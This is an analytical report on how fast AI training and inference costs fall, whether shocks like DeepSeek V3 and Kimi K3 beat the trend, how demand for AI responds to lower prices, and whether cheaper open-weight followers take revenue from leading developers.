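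Most of this progress doesn't reach developers with small computing budgets. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that a decade of Moore's law would bring through better chips. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some 250 times the 2023 budget in the calculation. It could therefore benefit fully from methods that work best at scale, so its success is weak evidence of what a university laboratory could do.

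Small developers can also save money by building on a larger model that already exists. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold over that period. The last model in that trend was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder on the larger model's outputs. The 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. For the best models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance to the amount of compute. Low-cost methods have mostly made existing abilities cheaper to reproduce after someone had already paid to develop them.

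### Better data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He guessed that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the designs of the two models do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

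Ho mainly credits better training data, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* also presents Millidge's case. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select the text carefully, add synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and spend billions on data. Distillation shows how large the effect can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But Ho admits that better data may not account for all of the progress, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

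In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) and Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which supports Ho's view, at least for small models. They trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed 12-fold, while moving from the oldest design to the newest cut it 3.7-fold.

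Multiplied together, those two gains would come to 44-fold. But the newest design with the newest text improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so here too the separate gains overlap.

The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations and were scored on easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Patel and Han think that careful selection of training text may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good. They also point out that many of the best designs made larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment this small cannot detect.

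The source of the saving affects how quickly a shock like DeepSeek's can spread. DeepSeek published V3's parameters and a detailed account of its methods, but not its training text. If much of the saving came from the training text, competitors who copied the methods would get only part of it.

### V3 against the trend

V3 is usually compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which it equalled or beat. Epoch AI estimated that V3 used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a similar ratio in chip time, with 2.8 million hours for V3 and 30.8 million for Llama, which used slightly better chips.

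At 3 times a year, a tenfold saving takes

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, about five months later. In that time, the trend predicts a saving of only 1.6-fold. V3 therefore seems to have been about six times better than it should have been. Faster trends reduce the surprise without removing it:

| Assumed yearly gain | Time needed for a tenfold saving | Expected saving in five months | V3's remaining lead |
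|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.6-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess) | 1 year | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's range) | 7 months | 5.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

Epoch AI nevertheless wrote that V3's improvement "should not be viewed as highly unusual". That view is compatible with the calculation if Llama was inefficient for its date, because the calculation assumes that Llama was on the trend line.

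There is some reason to think Llama was inefficient. It ran all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while V3 ran only 37 billion. The two trained on similar amounts of text, so this difference alone cut the number of operations about 11-fold. V3's design, a mixture of experts, was already well known by July 2024, but Meta had chosen not to use it. V3 also followed the usual relation between size and cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's shape and predicted 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

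The data of Mertens and colleagues allow a more direct test. They separated each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release date and developer. The difference between two developers can then be turned into compute:

efficiency ratio = 10^(difference between developers / effect of ten times more compute)

Among 61 large models from major developers, Meta has the lowest developer effect, at 2.03, compared with 2.43 for DeepSeek. Ten times more compute is worth 0.47, so the gap between the two developers is equivalent to about 7 times more compute. Multiplied by the factor of 1.6 expected from the trend, this would account for the whole tenfold saving.

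This is weak evidence. The sample of large DeepSeek models is small and probably includes V3 itself, which would make the calculation partly circular. In the full sample of 809 models, the order reverses, and Meta comes out about twice as efficient as DeepSeek.

The same study found more robust evidence that individual models vary widely in efficiency. Even after allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A tenfold gap between two models is well within that spread, so a single pair cannot show that the trend has broken.

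The answer changes if the comparison starts with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and cost an estimated 14 times as much to train as V3. Over 21 months, that is a 4.4-fold fall per year, or 3.1-fold after allowing for cheaper chips, which is almost exactly the usual trend. This probably understates DeepSeek's achievement, because V3 was a much better model, scoring 57% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4's 33%. V3 was probably ahead of the trend, but by much less than sixfold.

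### Did R1 and K3 beat it on price?

R1 looks more exceptional. It cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, prices should have roughly halved in that time. However, OpenAI had hardly any competition in reasoning models when it set its price, and Google was already selling a cheaper one when R1 appeared. So although R1's price was far below OpenAI's, it was not necessarily far below what the technology allowed.

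V3 did not stay the best value for long either. In Epoch AI's data, it was the cheapest model to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, at $0.48 per million tokens. Six weeks later, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher for $0.18.

There is no sign that K3 beat the trend. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain over K2, which came out a year earlier, in July 2025. That is slightly below the usual threefold gain per year. The figure includes gains from better data as well as new designs, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

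K3's price leads to the same conclusion. K3 cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference equal to four or five months of ordinary price falls, and it was a slightly weaker model. It was also far from the cheapest Chinese option. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compares its $15 per million output tokens with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 did not make AI suddenly cheaper, though some investors sold chip shares in July 2026 in the belief that AI had become so.

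## Does cheaper AI lower or raise spending on computing?

The price of a given level of AI ability falls several-fold a year, with or without a shock like DeepSeek's. If customers wanted a fixed amount of AI, the data centres now under construction would soon be far too large. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 reasoned roughly this way. American utilities and policymakers also began to doubt they would need all the planned power stations (MacCarthy and Klaus, *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase*, 2025).

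MacCarthy and Klaus themselves drew the opposite conclusion, that a lower price would very probably attract so many new customers that total computing would rise. Both sides agreed that AI was getting cheaper but disagreed about how strongly its use responds to price.

### The rebound effect

The extra use that follows a fall in price can cancel anywhere from a small part of the saving to more than all of it. A driver whose new car needs half as much fuel per mile may drive 20% further. The new car burns 60% as much fuel as the old one, so the extra driving cancels a fifth of the expected saving. If the driver went more than twice as far, fuel use would rise. Economists call that outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

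Satya Nadella of Microsoft invoked Jevons after the release of R1, but the history of coal proves only that a rebound can be large enough to raise total consumption. Epoch AI pointed out in early 2025 that most studies of modern energy use find a weaker rebound than that. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money. In 1865, factories, railways and ships could all use more coal if power became cheaper. Only evidence about AI can show whether it has as many potential uses.

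The number that matters is the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant and p is the price, then

use = A × p^(−e)

spending = p × use = A × p^(1 − e)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand. A tenfold fall in price has these effects:

| e | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
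| 1 | 10 times as much | The same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Spending here means what customers pay for AI. The effect on computing depends on why the price fell. If each answer now needs a tenth of the chip time, total chip time changes by the same factor as spending, so it rises only if e is above 1. But if sellers accepted thinner margins, each answer needs as much chip time as before, and demand for chips grows in line with use in every row of the table. A price war could therefore be good for chipmakers even if e is 0.5, as long as the sellers can afford it.

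### Cheaper models and better ones

This arithmetic holds the quality of AI fixed, but developers can use a saving to improve their models instead. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish the two possibilities in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), using terms that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced for savings in training data. They treat a model's performance as a curve that rises with the money invested in training, and the whole curve shifts when methods improve or chips get cheaper.

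The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which lets the biggest spenders stay ahead even as others match their earlier performance.

The access effect alone could easily reduce spending. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. More than ten developers would need to repeat Mosaic's work before the copies together cost more than the original. The performance effect gives leading developers a reason to keep spending, but Pilz and colleagues note that it weakens as performance nears its ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy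 since the early 2000s, so hardly anyone would pay for a more accurate program.

Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek's methods had a strong performance effect because V3's compressed cache and expert balancing method should help even in the largest training runs, whereas distillation mostly widens access. On this view, V3 gave leading developers a reason to train larger models than they had planned.

This step needs an extra assumption. In the formula built on Amodei's round numbers, doubling the training budget adds 6 points to the score whether the efficiency multiplier m is 1 or 2. A better method raises the score but does not make the next dollar more productive. If each point is worth V million dollars to the developer, profit in millions is

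V × (20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)) − C

and the budget that maximises it is C = 20V / ln(10), or about 8.7V. The multiplier has dropped out, so the developer spends exactly as much as before and gets a better model. Budgets grow only if high scores are worth disproportionately more than middling ones.

There is some evidence that they are. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models and found that each extra point on a broad index of test results was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. At that rate, the price rises by nearly 50% with every ten points. But the index alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and most customers bought tokens from models well below the best. Many uses seem to have the kind of ceiling that Pilz and colleagues described.

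Epoch AI's other mechanism is the substitution effect. If AI can do work that people or other tools do now, cheaper AI gives the companies that buy it a reason to move money from wages and other costs into AI. Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a fall in the price of AI raises AI's share of all spending. While that share is small, an elasticity of substitution above 1 is nearly the same condition as e being above 1.

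The history of ordinary computers fits both inferences. The cost of a calculation, adjusted for inflation, fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing equipment grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI wrote. Computing kept getting cheaper both before and after 2000, so lower costs alone cannot explain the rise. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, as happens with mobile phones once everyone has one. Absolute spending still grew modestly as the share fell, because the economy was growing.

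Epoch AI therefore made its forecast conditional on AI gaining new uses. If AI stopped at roughly the level of early 2025 chatbots, nearly everyone would soon have a good one, and a method that halved the computing needed per answer would mainly halve the total computing used. If AI keeps gaining new uses, and especially if it can replace workers, spending could rise enormously. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share that went to computing hardware.

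### How buyers respond to lower prices

The most careful estimates of e come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many models and hosts. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared the hosts of each model day by day, which removes differences in quality between models. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. The standard error in their strictest version is 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below 1.

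Even an elasticity of 1.1 is too high for the market as a whole. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to the total number of tokens used. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run. They did not rule one out in the long run, because companies take time to decide what to use AI for. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, put the elasticity at almost exactly 1, but it also used OpenRouter's figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

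In the summer of 2026, OpenAI provided something closer to an experiment by discounting two of its models, Luna and Terra, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. The discount was 50% for the first three days. OpenAI then cut its list prices as well, which took the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold. Taking the larger discounts as the price change gives

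Luna: e = log(13.8) / log(10) ≈ 1.1

Terra: e = log(5.6) / log(2.5) ≈ 1.9

Both figures are above 1, and use of Sol, a sister model that stayed at full price, rose only 11%. But much of the growth came from users switching from other companies' models. OpenAI's tokens on the platform nearly doubled while its share of all tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75, so total use grew by at most about 15%. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's revenue had already been growing by 29% a month, or about 17% over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods, so the discounts had no visible effect on total use.

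Use after the discount is equally hard to explain with a simple demand curve. The price of both models doubled when the discount ended, yet daily use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the discount. Luna and Terra had been available only since 9 July, so growing familiarity probably mattered more than price.

These estimates cover weeks or months, while the argument about data centres is about years. Over a longer period, e could be higher, because cheap AI lets companies build products that would not have been worth building before. But *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that small developers are very sensitive to price and that companies with AI built into their products are much less so. If that is right, e would fall as the second group grows.

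### Capital expenditure, tokens and chips since 2024

The largest cloud companies have not cut back. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, according to Fitzgerald, who compiles the figures from company reports.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Implied by Fitzgerald's comparison |
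| 2025 | $416 billion | Vanguard's figure for large cloud companies, possibly a slightly wider group |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | The four companies' guidance in October |

The companies' spending plans for 2026, which totaled at least $640 billion in January, also grew during the year. In early comments about 2027, Amazon said it expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google said it expects a significant rise.

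Meta expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year, yet in October it raised the lower end of its spending guidance by $5 billion. It presented the efficiency gain as a way to make Muse profitable, not as a reason to buy fewer chips.

Token volumes have grown faster than capital expenditure. Google publishes the number of tokens that customers process through direct access to its models. The table combines figures from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The last column shows how far the average price would have had to fall since the third quarter of 2025 to leave customers' total spending unchanged.

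| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Break-even fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Fourth, 2025 | Over 10 billion | 30% |
| First, 2026 | 16 billion | 56% |
| Second, 2026 | About 22 billion | 68% |
| Third, 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | 78% |

The price of reaching a given score on science questions has been falling by about 80% a year, which would be just enough to keep spending level. But customers have used much of the saving to move to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price paid by American businesses using the payments company Ramp fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. If Google's customers saw a similar fall, they were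 spending about 2.7 times as much as a year earlier.

Part of the growth in tokens comes from reasoning models writing longer answers rather than from more work getting done. This distinction hardly matters for chip demand, since longer answers also take chip time.

The shortage of chips matters more. Google said in July 2026 that it still could not get enough computing capacity to meet demand. According to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that engineers had freed capacity by using processors and storage more efficiently. She said customers had taken up that capacity, and demand still exceeded supply.

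That is a rebound in practice, since the saving went straight into more use, but it is weak evidence about e. When customers are queuing, they will fill any freed capacity at the existing price, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1.5. The elasticity starts to matter for chip orders once the queue has gone.

Shortages also push the spending figures both down and up. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter was $45.2 billion instead of the projected $50 billion because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Memory has also become very expensive. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung's margin reached a record 72% and that the company expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027. Some of the growth in capital expenditure therefore pays for higher prices rather than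 more computing.

### Did cheaper AI cause the increase?

Epoch AI observed that spending on AI computing had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. As with Nvidia's sales after R1, the rise may have had causes other than better algorithms. Better models, wider familiarity and competition between developers all increase demand at any given price, which raises A in the formula for spending.

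A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Capital expenditure grew about 2.9-fold from 2024 to 2026. Suppose that prices fell fivefold a year, or 25-fold in total, and that capital expenditure follows customers' spending. If nothing else changed demand, then

25^(e − 1) = 2.9, so e ≈ 1.3

Now suppose instead that demand would have grown tenfold even at constant prices. Then

10 × 25^(e − 1) = 2.9, so e ≈ 0.6

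In the first case, cheaper AI caused the whole boom. In the second, the boom happened even though cheaper AI cut spending to 29% of what it would otherwise have been. We can't tell which case is right from total capital expenditure and token use. The short-run estimates fit the second case somewhat better, though a long-run elasticity above 1 is still quite possible.

Spending rose either way, but the difference matters to an investor in chips if models stop improving. With e at 0.6 and no other source of growth, another fivefold fall in price would cut spending by nearly half.

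### A result that would refute the rebound claim

After every efficiency shock, people who sell chips or invest in AI have said that cheaper models are good for chip demand. Some expect the same result when prices rise. The investor Tunguz argues in *There's not enough AI* that the use of AI chips can keep growing even if AI prices double, because work that becomes too expensive for the best models will move to cheaper ones. This might be true, but that growth would need a different cause from growth that follows a price cut. Anyone who expects growth in both cases is relying on something other than efficiency to raise demand.

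Capital expenditure nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, so the prediction that cheaper models would soon reduce chip orders has already proved wrong.

A fair test of the rebound claim needs a year in which the price of a fixed quality of work falls at least threefold while chips are easy to obtain and companies can still borrow. If customers' total spending on AI across all suppliers and the chip time in use both fell, the claim would be false for that period. Chips must be easy to obtain because, in a shortage, waiting customers can take up any freed capacity and hide a weak response to lower prices. Companies must be able to borrow because a financial crisis could force them to cancel data centres even if customers wanted more AI.

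A rise in spending under the same conditions would not prove the claim, because A might have grown. The evidence would be stronger if all the main sellers made lasting price cuts at once and total spending then rose clearly above its earlier trend.

Ramp's data come closest so far to refuting the claim that cheaper AI raises spending. The top 1% of spenders, which provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, even though tokens had become much cheaper. The share of tokens going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, called this a "crack in the AI thesis" but not the bursting of a bubble.

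One month is too short to refute anything, and other figures from the same summer suggest the opposite. OpenAI reported that its business revenue grew by 32% from June to July, although Roytburg thinks most of this growth was taken from competitors. Anthropic's revenue was nearly 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. If the biggest customers kept cutting their spending for a year while prices fell and chips became plentiful, it would be hard to keep believing in a rebound larger than the saving.

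## Can cheaper followers gradually take the leaders' business?

Customers' spending on AI can keep growing while the companies that build the best models get a smaller share of it. On the steady disruption path, this happens because followers reproduce what the best models could do some months earlier and sell it for much less. The leaders can then charge high prices only for work that the cheaper models can't do.

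### How undercutting works

Followers start with what others have published, as Moonshot did when it used a version of DeepSeek's compressed cache in Kimi K3. Distillation gives them some of what the leaders keep secret. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

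Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese developers, and scaling01 found that Chinese models' scores had risen faster than those of American models since about the autumn of 2025, although American developers have more chips. Heavy copying could explain this, but so could the relative ease of following methods that others have found, or scaling01's choice of the two fastest-rising Chinese developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's success but far from all of it, because the model's size explained many of its gains.

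In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert predicted that restrictions on distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. That prediction may soon be tested, because Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. The lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If it did, it would be unclear which restriction was the cause, because the two came close together. An unchanged lag would suggest that distillation had never mattered much.

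Once a follower publishes a model's parameters, competition among hosts lowers its price towards the cost of running it. The leader then has to compete with that price on every task both models can do. In July 2026, the cost per task ranged from about two cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, nearly 140 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the saving, because Fable 5 can do many tasks that V4 Flash can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a fairer comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It paired models that did about equally well on cybersecurity tests and compared them only on tasks that both solved every time.

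| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |

DeepSeek's very low cost probably comes from its low price for text the model has already processed. An AI agent re-reads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are repeats. DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million repeated tokens and $1.74 per million new input tokens, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

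The saving is much smaller against the leaders' own cheap models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A leader can therefore keep some of the easy work, though only by charging a small model's price.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 tasks a month from a leader at $2.75 each, then finds that a follower's model can do 800 of them for two cents each. Switching those tasks cuts its monthly bill from $2,750 to $566. The leader loses $2,200 of revenue and the follower gains $16. Followers can therefore greatly reduce a leader's revenue while their own share of spending hardly rises.

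Figures from OpenRouter, the marketplace for tokens, fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights. Closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. These periods are almost a year apart, so that share may have fallen since, but open models could lead in tokens while closed models take most of the revenue. If both processed equal numbers of tokens and closed models cost 24 times as much per token, closed models would take 96% of the revenue.

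Lambert expects open models to take over repetitive automation, while closed models keep the market for assisting people who constantly bring them new problems. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Other organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. The leaders may also have an advantage that is hard to copy, because they can train on feedback from real work done with coding tools such as Claude Code.

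### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much work followers can take depends partly on how far behind they are. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and compared that score with the best models' earlier scores. Other measurements range from two months to eight. One of the latest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), counts the days between the first public closed model to reach a score and the publication of an open model's parameters.

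| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | Many fields | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Many fields | 64 days |

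How far V4 Pro appears to trail the leading models depends a lot on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them use questions that are not public.

| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
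|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | From a public platform | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44% | 60% |

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or write practice problems that closely resemble them. V4 Pro's weakness on the last two tests fits that explanation. But it also did badly on the cybersecurity challenges, which CAISI took from a public platform. Those challenges and PortBench both require long chains of actions, so V4 Pro may have been worse at this kind of work. Similarly, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks but almost seven months behind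 on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into dates. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 used the closed models scoring just above and just below it to estimate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. Trend lines through the best American and Chinese models instead gave 2.9 and 6.1 months on the same two indexes. Points and months correspond only loosely. Epoch AI's average lag of four months went with a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

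Raschka's figure of 64 days is for 4 November, when Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its own. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

K3.1 Pro seems further behind than that in actual use. It scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of work in a computer terminal. But it ranked only 13th overall on Agent Arena, though first among open models, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Agent Arena scores models by what happens in users' own sessions, including complaints, corrections and failed commands.

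It is not clear that the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and found that open models caught up with the first leading model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous one. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. But the trend has only three points, and the result depends on which model starts each era. The researchers also still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work, although K3 scored higher on their tests.

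In cybersecurity, AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, but warned that open models might not match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026. Results from the following months supported this warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 tests, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. Epoch AI published its figure of six to seven months in October.

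All these lags look backwards, measuring how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. A leader's revenue depends more on how long a new model will go without a cheap substitute. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend line in scaling01's analysis has Chinese models matching it in March 2027. That 11-month wait would be about twice the backward-looking lag, but it is a forecast from a fitted line, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

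### Do diminishing returns bring developers together?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will eventually close by itself. They start from a scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can lower. Each tenfold increase in C removes 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each absolute gain is smaller than the last.

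Now compare a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at the same level and raises its budget 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). After t years, the difference in loss is

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 14 is that number times 3.57. The gap widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially.

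This calculation uses the same rate of algorithmic progress for both developers. But an earlier study of progress from 2012 to 2023 found that many of the gains appear only in large training runs, and that very small runs improved perhaps 1.3-fold a year. The last column of the table uses that lower rate for the small developer.

| Years | Leader's budget, as a multiple | Gap with equal progress | Gap with scale-dependent progress |
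|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The argument still holds when gains depend on scale, because the floor eventually brings leaders and followers together. But scale-dependent gains make the gap between them several times wider after ten years and delay its peak.

A small gap in loss can also mean a large difference in usefulness. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, they look almost the same on single questions. But on a 100-step task, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in their own model, where tasks with more steps prolonged the leader's advantage. They also acknowledge that the argument assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text. Models that learn by trial and error, as R1 did, can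 acquire abilities that such text does not contain, so a formula for how well models predict that text may not apply to them.

Their market evidence is mixed. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or wider.

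The companies that undercut the leaders aren't meek in this sense. Moonshot's models are large enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale. *Meek Models* is more relevant to whether university laboratories and small firms will one day have good models of their own. Moonshot threatens OpenAI by copying and charging less, which it can do even if returns don't diminish.

### Are cheap rivals already taking revenue?

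Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, even though K3 came out early in that quarter. If followers were undercutting the leader, they had not yet stopped it from growing.

OpenAI seems at first to fit the theory better. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reported that the news contributed to a fall in technology shares on 4 December.

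The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies, itself and Anthropic, had risen from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September. It then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that describes a chart the Journal made from OpenRouter data. The chart leaves out all other developers, so it doesn't show how much business either company lost to cheap models, but it suggests that many customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, its most expensive competitor.

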